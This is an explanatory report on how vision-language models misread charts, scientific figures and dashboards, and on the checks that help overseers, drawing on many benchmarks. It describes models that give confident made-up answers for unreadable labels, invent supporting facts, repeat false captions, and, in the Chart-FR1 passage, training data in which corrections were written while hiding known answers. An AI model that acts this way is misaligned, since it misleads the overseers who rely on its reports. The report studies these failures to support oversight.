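Suppose a plot shows a run's validation score rising to 0.70 and then falling to 0.67. "The run stays above the dashed baseline" describes an invented element if the plot has no baseline. "The score improves throughout" describes an invented trend, and "the final score is 0.72" gives a wrong value. "The score fell because the learning rate was too high" includes a cause that the plot cannot support. An overseer can disprove the first three by looking at the plot or the log. The fourth might be true, but testing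 it would require the run's settings and probably another run.

### How often descriptions go wrong

In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had people mark the errors in 1,187 captions written by six systems, producing a dataset called CHOCOLATE. At least one factual error appeared in 82% of the captions and 52% of the sentences. The error categories include wrong values, wrong labels, trends in the wrong direction, and wrong magnitudes, such as "sharply" for a gentle slope. They also include out-of-context errors, where the caption mentions something that does not appear on the chart.

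GPT-4V, one of the strongest models at the time, was much better at reporting values when they were printed on the chart. On charts from the Pew Research Center, which usually print values, 8% of its statements about values were wrong, compared with 40% on a collection of simpler charts where printed values were less common. Its error rates for trends, which a model has to work out rather than copy, were closer together, at 17% and 21%, although the first figure comes from only 12 statements.

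More recent models make fewer errors. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ChartFI*, asked seven models to describe 896 complex charts from research papers in at least 150 words. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each description against the image. The faithfulness score is the share of statements without an error:

faithfulness = 1 − (wrong statements / all statements)

GPT-5.4 scored 95.0%, Gemini 3 Flash 94.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 87.1% and Llama 4 Scout 73.5%. To choose a checking method, the researchers used 16 descriptions with 938 checkable points, or about 59 each. With that many points, GPT-5.4 would make about three errors per description. The chosen method also missed about 12% of the errors in that trial.

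False trends often start with a small misreading. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that models matched colours to the wrong categories and misjudged the heights of bars and lines, then inferred wrong trends and comparisons from those readings.

All seven models were weak at explaining causes. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 2.54 on a five-point scale for how well a description explained why a pattern occurred. Every model scored lower on this than on the other four measures of specialist knowledge. A description with no explanation would also score badly, so a low mark does not necessarily mean that a model invented a cause. Some explanations were too general to check. For example, a model might write that larger models benefit from stronger reasoning ability, without linking this to any result on the chart.

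A model can also support a correct answer with invented facts. *CrossPanel* (2026) checked 3,765 responses from 15 models to questions about scientific figures. In one response, InternVL3.5-38B named the right item but based its answer on a change of about −10 percentage points instead of −6. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered more questions correctly than GPT-5.4 mini, but fewer when the supporting facts also had to be right. An overseer who checks only a summary's conclusion could therefore pass on false numbers.

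### Questions the chart cannot answer

Models can invent answers when users ask about something the chart does not show. *ChartHal* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,062 questions about charts from CharXiv. Some questions had nothing to do with the chart, some asked for a missing detail, such as a year outside the plotted range, and some began with a statement that the chart contradicts. The rest were ordinary questions. The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses for five of the models.

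| Model | Unrelated | Missing detail | Contradicted premise | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 65.1 | 69.8 | 19.1 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 58.6 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 67.8 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.9 | 36.9 | 6.7 | 54.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.2 | 16.0 | 9.1 | 79.9 | 27.0 |

GPT-5-mini did best of the models tested on ordinary questions but was among the worst at noticing when a question had no answer. Ordinary chart tests would not have revealed this weakness. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from the default to high barely changed its overall score, which went from 34.4% to 34.5%.

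The scores for contradicted premises may overstate how often models were misled. A response passed only if it pointed out the contradiction, so one that used the right figures without mentioning the contradiction could fail.

The models also had no instruction saying they could decline to answer. In a separate experiment on CharXiv's unanswerable questions, adding such an instruction raised Qwen2.5-VL 3B's score from 1.4% to 76.0% and the 7B version's from 18.0% to 56.6%. Wang, Cui and colleagues conclude that the instruction makes models too ready to decline, but their experiment cannot show this because it included no answerable questions.

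A model that often declines to answer will catch more unanswerable questions, but it may also decline answerable ones. A test on diagrams from scientific papers suggests that this concern is reasonable. In *Can Multimodal Foundation Models Understand Schematic Diagrams?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 88.0% of unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 85.0% for human experts and 33.8% for o4-mini. On answerable questions about experimental results, however, o4-mini scored 86.0% and Gemini 57.8%.

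### SciFigBench

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models describe a figure with how they behave when part of it is unreadable or the user says something false about it. The test, SciFigBench, has 250 figures from 187 research papers (99 bar charts, 99 line plots and 52 pie charts). People spent more than 600 hours writing descriptions and checking questions.

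Each of eight models first described every figure. GPT-4o compared the description with the figure, an expert's description and a checklist of N items, and software converted its findings into penalty points. With P points in total, the score is

max(0, 100 − 100P/(5N))

A major factual error adds five penalty points, which lowers the score by about 7 points on a bar chart, whose checklist has 14 items. For each figure, the models also answered four questions involving counting, calculation, comparison or patterns.

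The researchers then tried to mislead the models in four ways:

- A question took for granted an element that was not there. One asked how some results compared with "the benchmark line" on a chart that had no such line.
- A question contained a false number, such as an error count of about 20 when the chart showed 14.
- A question asked for information that the chart could not provide, such as statistical significance.
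- A caption mixed two or three false claims with accurate ones.

For the questions, a response earned full marks for rejecting the premise or admitting that the chart lacked the information, half marks for hedging, and none for accepting the premise. For the captions, the score is the share of false claims on which the model's description followed the image rather than the caption, counting only claims that the description addressed.

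In a final test, the researchers blurred a label that nobody could work out from the rest of the figure and asked the model what the label was. The table shows all the results on a scale of 0 to 100, where higher is better. The last column is the percentage of blurred-label questions on which the model acknowledged that something was unclear.

| Model | Description | Questions | Absent element | False number | Missing information | False caption | Admits blur |
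|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 78.4 | 77 | 75 | 92 | 89 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 81.0 | 88 | 91 | 95 | 89 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 48.5 | 63 | 76 | 94 | 74 | 19 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 80.8 | 58.4 | 67 | 64 | 94 | 54 | 15 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 78.9 | 51.0 | 40 | 44 | 88 | 43 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 74.4 | 40.6 | 23 | 37 | 73 | 30 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.1 | 27.2 | 17 | 24 | 93 | 38 | 8 |
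| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 8.6 | 4 | 4 | 56 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were only 1.4 points apart on description but 63 points apart on reporting that a label was unreadable. (One figure caption in the paper gives Gemini's rate as 90%, but the main text and full results both give 71%.) A good description score is therefore poor evidence that a model will report what it can't read. Newer models have since replaced both, so this comparison doesn't show which developer's current model reports unreadable labels more reliably.

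The description score is also a weak check for invented content. People reviewed 120 of the descriptions and found invented content in 30. GPT-4o flagged only two of those, because it tended to accept plausible inventions.

### Why an absent element is hard to reject

On average, the eight models scored 47 when a question referred to an element missing from the chart and 52 when it contained a false number. Oamen and colleagues write that missing elements misled all eight models more than false numbers did, but their results show this for only five. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL 235B scored slightly higher with missing elements, and Phi-4 scored the same on both. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the largest gaps, scoring 63 with missing elements and 76 with false numbers.

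The researchers' explanation is that a question about "the benchmark line" assumes the line exists and asks about something else. They compare this with a 1975 study by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, in which asking witnesses about "the broken headlight" led some to remember a headlight that was never there. A false number is easier to check because the model can find the bar and compare the two values, whereas it has to search the whole chart to reject an absent line.

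This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of wording, because the two kinds of question also contained different falsehoods. A cleaner test would use the same falsehood twice, once as an explicit claim ("the chart has a benchmark line at 20") and once as an assumption.

The prompt also helped the models with these questions by telling them to say clearly if something was not in the figure. An overseer's question would not normally include that reminder. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 scored 77 on absent elements here, while the earlier GPT-5 scored only 30.8% on missing details in ChartHal, though the questions and scoring also differed.

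### What happens when a label is unreadable

In one blurred figure, the hidden label was "Academic Funding". When asked for this label, GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the figure, and gave no sign of doubt. Nothing in the prompts for these questions suggested that part of the image might be unreadable.

GPT-4o graded each response separately on whether it mentioned a problem and whether it gave a specific answer, which the researchers call fabricating. A response such as "the label is obscured but appears to be X" counts as both. GPT-5.2 mentioned a problem in 8% of its responses and gave a specific answer in 96%, so at least 4% did both. Across the eight models, 5% to 14% of the specific answers were right. Even if 14% of GPT-5.2's specific answers were right, it would have given a wrong answer to about 83 of every 100 questions.

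Guessing is more defensible when the rest of the figure contains clues, such as a regular sequence of axis labels. The researchers tested this on 215 figures. When the models gave a specific answer, Gemini was right 66% of the time and GPT-5.2 59%. GPT-5.2 can evidently use such clues, but it also answers when a figure has none.

GPT-5.2 mentioned a problem in 23% of its open descriptions of the same blurred figures, compared with 8% of its answers when asked directly about the label. For at least 15% of the figures, it mentioned the problem in its description but not in its answer, so it must have been able to detect that something was wrong.

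Oamen and colleagues attribute the difference to training that rewards models for being helpful. On this view, a model is more likely to express doubt in an open description because a direct question pushes it towards a definite answer. They measured the difference but did not test the cause, which would require comparing versions of a model before and after that training. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, acknowledging a problem in 71% of direct answers and 59% of descriptions, so if helpfulness training is responsible, it does not affect every model in the same way.

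The wording of the question may have contributed. "What label appears in the second legend entry?" implies that the label is readable, just as a question about "the benchmark line" implies that the line exists. An open request to describe the figure doesn't imply either, and a model can mention the blur in its description.

### Captions that contradict the chart

Overseers rarely see a plot without text around it. A dashboard panel might still be titled "Reward recovering after fix" weeks after the reward has fallen again. Oamen and colleagues tested the effect of false text by altering the captions of 100 figures. They kept about 70% of each caption accurate and changed minor details that a reader would be less likely to check.

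GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the image on 89% of the false claims that their descriptions addressed. Both resisted false numbers better than false trends: GPT-5.2 scored 94 on numbers and 84 on trends, and Gemini scored 95 and 80. The samples are small, and the difference is clearer for Gemini than for GPT-5.2, but it suggests that models are more likely to repeat a title's false description of a curve's shape in their summaries than a wrong value.

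Weaker models relied much more on the caption. Phi-4 repeated 95% of the false claims it addressed. Gemma 3 27B resisted more false claims than Qwen3-VL 30B (38 versus 30) even though its descriptions were worse, so description quality does not fully explain which models repeat false claims from captions.

### Damaged and partly hidden images

People sometimes give models a photo of a screen, a compressed screenshot or a partly covered plot. Of the simple changes tested in SciFigBench, tilting figures by 15 degrees did the most harm, lowering GPT-5.2's description score from 91.6 to 70.2 and Gemini's from 90.2 to 72.0. Low contrast lowered each model's score by about 5 points, and added noise made almost no difference.

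Showing the figure on its original page, surrounded by text, lowered GPT-5.2's score to 77.8 and Gemini's to 83.8. Llama 4 Maverick's score fell from 81.4 to 63.0. The images were intact, but the figure took up less of each one, as a panel does in a full-page screenshot of a dashboard.

*CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied ten kinds of visual damage to ChartQA charts, including blur, fading, speckles and obstructions. The researchers set the levels of damage by testing 42 people. At the easy level, at least 90% of them could still answer a question about the chart, and at the hard level, at least one could. The table gives accuracy for four of the models tested, all now old.

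| Model | Undamaged | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.8 | 85.5 | 75.2 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 45.5 |
| TinyChart | 83.6 | 77.9 | 57.5 | 28.5 |
| ChartAssistant | 79.9 | 48.3 | 38.0 | 24.9 |

TinyChart and ChartAssistant, which were trained specifically on charts, did better than GPT-4o on clean images but worse on badly damaged ones. Damage that hardly troubled people lowered ChartAssistant's accuracy by more than 30 points. Moured and colleagues suggest that such models learn from too many clean, artificial charts. Spelling mistakes in the question also lowered accuracy, by up to 11 points for GPT-4o.

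The researchers then replaced the charts with black images. Qwen2.5-VL still got 14.9% of the human-written questions right. It could answer some from general knowledge, such as one about the leading cause of death in the United States, and guess some numbers closely enough to fall within the 5% tolerance. A correct answer about a familiar subject is therefore weak evidence that a model has read the chart.

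When a chart image is degraded, whether a model mentions the problem matters as much as how far its accuracy falls. In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) gave three models 100 charts and asked which of several statements about each was false. When the charts were badly out of focus, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% to 54%, and it mentioned the poor image quality or asked for a better image in 20 cases. With heavy noise, its accuracy was 59%, and it never did either. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 25 charts with severe motion blur but none with heavy pixelation.

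Shin and colleagues covered up to 7% of each image, choosing areas with important content such as axis labels and legends. Accuracy fell by 10 points for GPT-4o, 11 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Covering a similar area in one random block lowered Gemini's accuracy by only one point. They found that models often answered from whatever remained visible without noting that anything was covered. A pop-up box over a dashboard's legend could have the same effect, and a summary of the panel might not mention that the legend was hidden.

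### Can stated confidence help?

An overseer could ask the model how sure it is and check only the doubtful readings. This works if the model reports lower confidence for readings that are more likely to be wrong. A model that reads 80% of charts correctly and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy on average. But the overseer can't use that confidence to tell which charts the model has misread.

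*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes experiments on general images in which researchers replaced a model's account of the image, its reasoning or its answer with a substantially different one. The model's stated confidence often changed little. Training to improve calibration made this lack of response more common, even though average calibration looked good. If the same is true of charts, a model could report high confidence in a reading whether or not it had matched the line to the right legend entry.

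*VL-Calibration* (2026) reports a review of 1,000 responses, again to general images, in which confident wrong answers came mainly from details the model had invented or misperceived. Asking the model to double-check its arithmetic would not help with these errors, because they occur before the arithmetic.

An overseer also cannot assume that a larger model will be better at declining to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested whether models decline questions that cannot be answered from the evidence. It found that size made almost no difference and that extra training in reasoning made models worse at declining. The results on charts are less uniform. In ChartHal, Qwen2.5-VL scored 25.3% on questions about missing details at both 7 and 32 billion parameters, but 69.8% at 72 billion. In SciFigBench, Qwen3-VL flagged unreadable labels in 7% of cases at both 8 and 30 billion parameters,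 and in only 15% at 235 billion.

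## Zooming, measuring and using the data behind the chart

A model often reads a chart better if it first crops and enlarges part of it, measures positions with code, or converts the whole chart to a table. Each method removes some errors and leaves others. An overseer who has the underlying data can have the model query the numbers instead of reading the image.

### Cropping and enlarging

Cropping a panel from the original file keeps detail that would be lost if software shrank the whole image to fit a provider's limits. Cropping the shrunken copy doesn't help, because the detail is already gone. Suppose a 3840 × 2160 screenshot holds twelve panels in four columns and three rows, so each panel is 960 × 720 pixels. On Anthropic's standard tier, the screenshot shrinks to 1456 × 819, which leaves 364 × 273 pixels per panel. A panel cropped from the original fits within the limits at full size,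 with about seven times as many pixels.

Enlarging a small image spreads its detail over more visual tokens, although it adds no new detail. For example, two lines 10 pixels apart can fall inside one 28-pixel token. If the image is enlarged to four times its width and height, the lines are 40 pixels apart and can no longer fall inside the same token.

GPT-4o was more accurate at higher resolutions in *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), which tested models on plots of heart signals. It scored 31.0% on plots drawn at 25 dots per inch, 41.6% at 50 and 44.2% at 100.

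Even with a sharper image, the model must estimate by eye where a point sits on the axis. *ChartAgent* (Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a GPT-4o agent with different tools. General image tools, such as cropping and zooming, raised accuracy by 2.6 points overall and by only one point on numerical questions about charts without printed values. Tools made for charts raised it by 32.6 points overall and 38.8 points on those numerical questions. The test used single charts, so cropping probably helped less than it would on a full dashboard.

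A crop can also cut off the legend or the axis labels that a row of panels shares. Under the tool-selection rules in *OpenVisTool* (2026), models should crop when a chart has several panels, a dense legend or small tick labels, and draw a guide line to the axis when they need a value.

Some models only describe taking a second look. *Chart-FR1* trains a model to name the region and text it is relying on, then correct itself. In one training example, the model reads a bar as 1320, then returns to it and finds the printed label 1290. GPT-5 wrote these corrections after seeing the right answers, and was told not to reveal that it knew them. A model trained on such examples could learn to write convincing corrections without looking again, so an overseer should ask for the cropped image itself.

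### Measuring pixels with code

A model that can run code can apply the axis formulas instead of estimating. It reads the tick labels, records each tick's pixel position, and fits a line that converts pixel positions to values. It then locates the mark, often by colour, and converts its position to a value. *ChartAgent* (2025), which is separate from Kaur and colleagues' system of the same name, fits the line by linear regression.

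Fitting a line to all the ticks averages out small errors in locating them. It also shows whether the axis is logarithmic. Suppose ticks labelled 1, 10 and 100 sit at pixels 300, 200 and 100. The best straight line through those values gives 37 for the middle tick instead of 10, while a line through their logarithms fits all three exactly. A misread tick label often shows up as one tick well off the line.

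Measuring positions on a chart stops models from rounding values to the nearest tick and prevents most errors in reading between the ticks of a logarithmic axis. On charts without printed values, Kaur and colleagues' tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy within a 5% tolerance from 36.2% to 60.8%. Accuracy rose from 37% to 63% on charts with several lines and from 75% to 81% on charts with one line, but did not change on radar charts.

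The remaining risk is that the agent measures the wrong thing, because code that follows the wrong line still returns a precise number. Most of the agent's failures came from its vision tools, such as when a legend covered the data, a line blended into the background or two series overlapped. In a sample of 30 attempts, the tools worked the first time in half. The agent noticed a problem in the other half and fixed about 70% of those, which left unresolved tool errors in 15% of all attempts.

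### Converting the chart to a table

DePlot, from 2023, turned a plot into a text table for a language model to reason over. It relied heavily on printed numbers. In Kaur and colleagues' tests, it answered 70.1% of questions correctly when the charts had printed values and 28.2% when they didn't.

Newer methods use more training data and add a checking step. *ChartNet* (2026) pairs each chart image with its table and plotting code. In *ChartLens* (2026), a model compares several candidate tables with the chart, picks the best and repairs it. The repair prompt tells the model to add missing series, delete invented ones and copy printed values exactly. If the values aren't printed on the chart, the model still has to estimate them from the axis.

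A table mainly helps by separating reading from reasoning. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions that compared, added or subtracted two values from a ChartQA chart. In separate tasks, each model had to extract the two values, solve the problem from the correct values without the image, and answer directly from the image. In 40.2% to 75.6% of the wrong direct answers, the model had done the first two tasks correctly.

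Training the models to write down the values before answering fixed 90.2% to 99.6% of these failures, but some correct answers were still based on wrong values. On ordinary ChartQA questions, always preferring the reasoned answer lowered accuracy because it replaced many correct direct answers.

*ChartGalaxy++* (2026) also found that giving models a text description of a chart's structure (its elements and how they relate) improved accuracy for all ten models tested. Text containing numbers helped most.

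A well-formed table can still be wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 240 flowcharts in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*. The open model Qwen3.5-122B answered 27% to 29% of questions correctly from the image, 23% from the text it had extracted from the image, and 87% from the original source. Retrying the malformed extractions raised the number of usable text versions from 196 to 238, but accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

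That comparison exaggerates the reading problem, because some answers used names that appeared in the source but not in the image. But the gap was just as large on questions about which boxes led into or out of a given box. Flowcharts aren't plots, but the same caution applies to a table extracted from a training curve. Software can confirm that the table has the right columns without detecting that the names of two lines have been swapped.

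### Scientific images with and without tools

Tools have raised scores on CharXiv and Chartography, and they also help with less familiar images. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) collected 161 tasks from professional life-science work, and many of the images are not charts. Flow cytometry plots, which show measurements of individual cells, make up 14.3% of the tasks. Most of the rest involve gels, cell images, evolutionary trees, maps of DNA molecules, or protein and chemical structures.

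The table shows average accuracy over three runs, first from the image alone and then with code for cropping, zooming and measuring. The last column shows how many times more tokens each attempt used with tools.

| Model | Image only | With tools | Token use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4 | 65.8 | 139× |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9 | 64.2 | 28× |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5 | 60.7 | 432× |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5 | 45.8 | 37× |
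| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5 | 40.4 | 11× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5 | 35.2 | 285× |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8 | 7.0 | 10× |

The software around the model also affects the score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.1% in OpenAI's own coding agent, against 40.4% in the one used for this table. Even the best combination failed about a third of the tasks. Lau and colleagues found that the remaining failures mostly involved the conventions of a type of image or other specialist knowledge, which zooming does not provide.

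In November, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, repeated the test with newer models in *VIALS-AA* (2026). It gave the models code and image-inspection tools, ran each of the 161 tasks three times, and scored the results by pass^3. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. The leading models in Lau and colleagues' tests without tools had scored below 17% on the same measure, but the improvement reflects better models as well as tools.

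Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks in at least one of three runs, but Kimi solved only 45% in all three. Kimi was therefore right on some runs and wrong on others for about 30% of tasks, compared with about 12% for Astra. Asking again would expose many of these inconsistent answers but would help less on the roughly one quarter of tasks that each model never solved.

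Models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When Lau and colleagues asked models without tools to rate their confidence in their answers, even high-confidence answers were correct at most 30% of the time.

Inspecting charts more did not reliably produce better answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Cost per task ranged from 2 cents for GPT-6 Luna to $1.77 for Grok 4.7.

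### Three readings of one gel

One question uses an image of a gel, a slab of jelly that separates proteins by size. Lighter proteins travel further down, and a ladder of bands with known weights serves as the vertical axis. The task is to find the weight range of protein spot 22, which has a printed number and an arrow beside it. The correct answer is 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa, a unit of molecular weight).

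GPT-6 Astra opened the image, which is only 412 × 409 pixels, enlarged it four times and gave the right answer in six turns, without measuring anything.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It cropped the area around the spot, measured the ladder bands, increased the contrast and interpolated on a logarithmic scale. Its code gave these weights:

| What it measured | Vertical position (pixels from the top) | Weight (kDa) |
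|---|---|---|
| Centre of the printed "22" | 159.0 | 53.0 |
| Tip of the arrow | 168.5 | 49.7 |
| Centre of the faint spot | 172.0 | 48.7 |

The spot is 13 pixels below the label, and over that distance the weight falls from 53.0 to 48.7 kDa, or about 0.65% per pixel. The 50 kDa boundary is therefore near pixel 168, about four pixels above the centre of the spot. Sonnet measured the spot itself and also gave the right answer.

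Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at 20 images, using grids, reference lines and labelled pixels, and answered 50 to 70 kDa. It cited the printed label and the label's pointer in its final answer, which suggests that it measured from the annotation instead of the faint spot. More precise arithmetic would not have helped, because the label is above the 50 kDa line.

The same thing could happen on a training plot with a note such as "best checkpoint" printed above a point. An overseer can guard against it by asking the model to return the image with the measured pixel marked.

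### Querying the underlying data

If the log behind a chart is available, the model can query it for a particular run, measure and range of steps. The query returns the logged values, so the model doesn't have to estimate them from pixels and axes. This helps when values are close, such as losses of 2.04 and 2.07, which are hard to tell apart on a crowded plot.

Exact values can still come from the wrong series or the wrong time range. A query could use the wrong one of LLMZero's two similarly named measures, for example. In LLMZero's music theory run, a query for the best validation score would return 0.70 over the whole run but 0.67 from step 25 onwards. A summary that used 0.70 to describe the run's current state would miss the decline.

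Access to the data doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion either. LLMZero had every measure as text when it tightened five settings in that run and made the score worse.

A query is easier to check than a reading by eye because it leaves a record of which run, column and steps the model used. An overseer can also run the query again.

Sometimes only an image is available, as with a figure in another company's report, a screenshot from an old incident, or a dashboard whose logs have expired. With a gel or a microscope photograph, the image is itself the original record. In all these cases, cropping and measuring are the best options.

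### The same questions with an image and with data

Several studies have asked models the same questions with a chart and with the numbers behind it. *Format Matters* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve open models claims from scientific papers, with the evidence either as a text table or as a chart. Eleven did better with the table. People did about equally well with both, scoring 94 with tables and 96 with charts on a sample of 50 claims.

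*ViSTA* (2026) made a similar comparison using clinical measurements recorded over time, and *TimeSeriesExamAgent* made one using heart signals. The table shows accuracy, except in the first two rows, which show an F1 score that weights supported and refuted claims equally.

| Material | Model | From the chart | From the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.5 | 86.3 |
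| Scientific claims | InternVL3 38B | 62.5 | 82.4 |
| Clinical measurements | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.2 | 90.5 |
| Clinical measurements | GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| Heart signals | Gemma 3 27B | 49.7 | 42.1 |
| Heart signals | GPT-4o | 41.6 | 40.1 |

The heart signals may be an exception because of their length. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* attributes the lower scores on data given as text to very long prompts. *KairosVL* (2026) reports the same problem with readings taken every half minute. A few hours of data took too many tokens to be practical as text, while a large plot took only about 1,500. Models also copied long stretches of the numbers as they reasoned. Running code on a file avoids this because the numbers don't have to be in the prompt.

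When models described charts in writing, having the data helped some of them report numbers correctly but did not stop them speculating. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026) gave three models 102 charts with and without supporting material, such as data tables and captions. Adding this material to the image raised the share of numbers that matched the source by 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 6.6 for Llama 4 Scout, with no clear change for Gemini 3.5 Flash. There was no consistent gain from adding the image when models already had the material. When the prompt asked about real-world significance, the models labelled 73.9% of their own claims as speculative, and the share stayed above half whether or not they had the data.

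Plots have a clearer advantage when the question is about shape. Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025), in *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe made-up datasets containing clusters, curves or outliers. When there were four or five clusters, a correct scatter plot made GPT-4.1 at least 2.3 times as likely to count them correctly, and Claude at least 1.7 times. This fits the FUGU result that supplying correct coordinates often made small models worse at judging patterns. Neither model could run code, so the experiment does not show whether a cluster-finding program would have helped more than the plot.

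An overseer may therefore want to supply both the log, for values, and a plot, for shape. The two have to match, because models rarely point out when they don't. Li and colleagues paired clustered data with a plot of different data in 800 trials, and the models mentioned the discrepancy in only seven. Accuracy was also lower than with the numbers alone. Drawing the plot from the log when asking the question avoids using an old screenshot that no longer matches the data.

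## Reading dashboards

A dashboard puts many panels on one screen and lets viewers use filters, time ranges and clicks to change which data each panel covers. Some of these selections don't appear in a screenshot, so a model can read a panel correctly and still answer the wrong question. For example, if an engineer asks for a system's error rate, the model might correctly read 1% from a panel that covers only one region, when the rate across all regions could be much higher.

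### Filters and linked views

A filter at the top of a dashboard may not apply to every panel below it. *Adding and editing user-defined dashboard filters*, from Google Cloud's manual for the dashboard software Looker, explains which filter takes precedence when several cover the same field. A selection made by clicking on a chart overrides a panel's own filter, which overrides the dashboard's filter, which usually overrides any filter in the panel's underlying query. If a viewer selects Europe for the whole dashboard but one panel has its own filter for Asia, that panel shows Asia. A model relying on the dashboard filter would mislabel that panel's numbers as European.

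Dashboard designers can also collapse the filter bar or put filters behind a "More" button. A screenshot then shows the numbers without the filters that produced them.

Many dashboards link their charts, so that clicking a bar in one filters the others. IBM's *What happened to my data* warns users of Cognos dashboards that they can easily forget what they clicked. An engineer who clicks on one model version to investigate a complaint, then asks an AI to summarize a screenshot of the dashboard, may get accurate numbers for that version alone. Resetting the filters before taking the screenshot would prevent this.

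### Time ranges

Panels on the same dashboard can cover different periods. In Grafana, a program for monitoring software systems, a panel can have its own time range or show data from two hours earlier than the rest, according to its maker, Grafana Labs. Grafana normally shows a notice on such a panel, but a setting listed in Grafana Labs' *QueryOptionsSpec* can hide it. Two spikes that line up on the page may therefore have happened two hours apart, and a model could report one as the cause of the other.

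A panel's own time range can also stop applying. Broadcom's *DX Dashboard question regarding relative time setting in Query options* describes panels that were set to show the last 15 minutes but showed the entire day when a user picked a fixed date range from the calendar. Broadcom replied that the software was working as designed.

Looker's "Last 7 Days" includes the current, unfinished day. If a system logs about 1,000 errors a day at a steady rate and an engineer takes a screenshot at 6 a.m., the last bar of a daily chart shows about 250. A model could read that bar correctly and still report a 75% drop in errors that hasn't happened.

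According to Grafana Labs, Grafana automatically groups data into longer intervals when a user zooms out. Suppose 60% of requests fail for one minute and none fail for the rest of the hour. With steady traffic, a panel that plots one average per minute shows a spike of 60%, while one that plots one average per hour shows 1%. A summary based on the hourly panel could correctly give the peak hourly error rate as 1%, but that wouldn't help someone looking for short outages.

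Models also differ in how well they handle dates and times. Holmes' *Frontier 5* (2026) reports test results for a monitoring agent. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models passed all 15 attempts at date-and-time tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 11.

### Alert colours

Dashboards often colour a value green or red depending on whether it has crossed a preset threshold. If the threshold for errors is 5%, a rise from 1% to 4% leaves the panel green. A model's summary that "all panels are green" would be correct but omit the fourfold increase. An overseer can avoid this by asking for the value, the threshold and the recent change along with the colour.

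A panel that looks healthy may also have stopped receiving data, because an error count of zero can mean that there were no errors or that no data arrived. *The SVOM French Science Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes how the team supporting an astronomy satellite uses Grafana alert rules to detect missing data, as well as overloaded processors and full disks.

### Summarising 20 panels

If a model reads each panel correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will read every panel on a 20-panel dashboard correctly about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). To get all 20 right 95% of the time, it would need to read each panel correctly about 99.7% of the time.

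Errors on real dashboards may cluster, as they did in ChartR. The model would then get more dashboards entirely right, but it would still average 0.6 errors per dashboard, with more of them on the difficult ones.

If the model also overlooks a relevant filter or time range on 2% of panels, it interprets about 95% of panels correctly (0.97 × 0.98) and gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. Limiting the summary to three panels doesn't avoid the problem, because the model still has to read the other 17 correctly to know that they can be left out.

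There is little evidence on how accuracy changes with the number of panels. *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, from October 2026, tested mostly small or cheap GPT, Claude and Gemini models on 200 computer-generated figures, about 41% of which had several panels, and collected 33,560 usable answers. Some models were less accurate at identifying chart types in figures with more panels, but Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini with high reasoning were not. Running that GPT model on all the questions cost about $55, compared with less than $1 for GPT-5.4 nano, the least accurate model.

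The test leaves out two things that a dashboard summary needs. No question combined values from different panels, so the results don't show whether a model can connect a rise in delays on one panel with a rise in traffic on another. The models also answered each question in a separate request, which is easier than describing every panel at once.

### DashboardQA

An agent can change the settings on a live dashboard itself. *DashboardQA* (Kartha, Masry and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 112 interactive dashboards from Tableau Public, a site where people share dashboards. Its 405 question-answer pairs are grouped into 292 tasks, because some tasks are conversations with several linked questions. Other tasks involve multiple-choice, factual or hypothetical questions, or require information from more than one dashboard.

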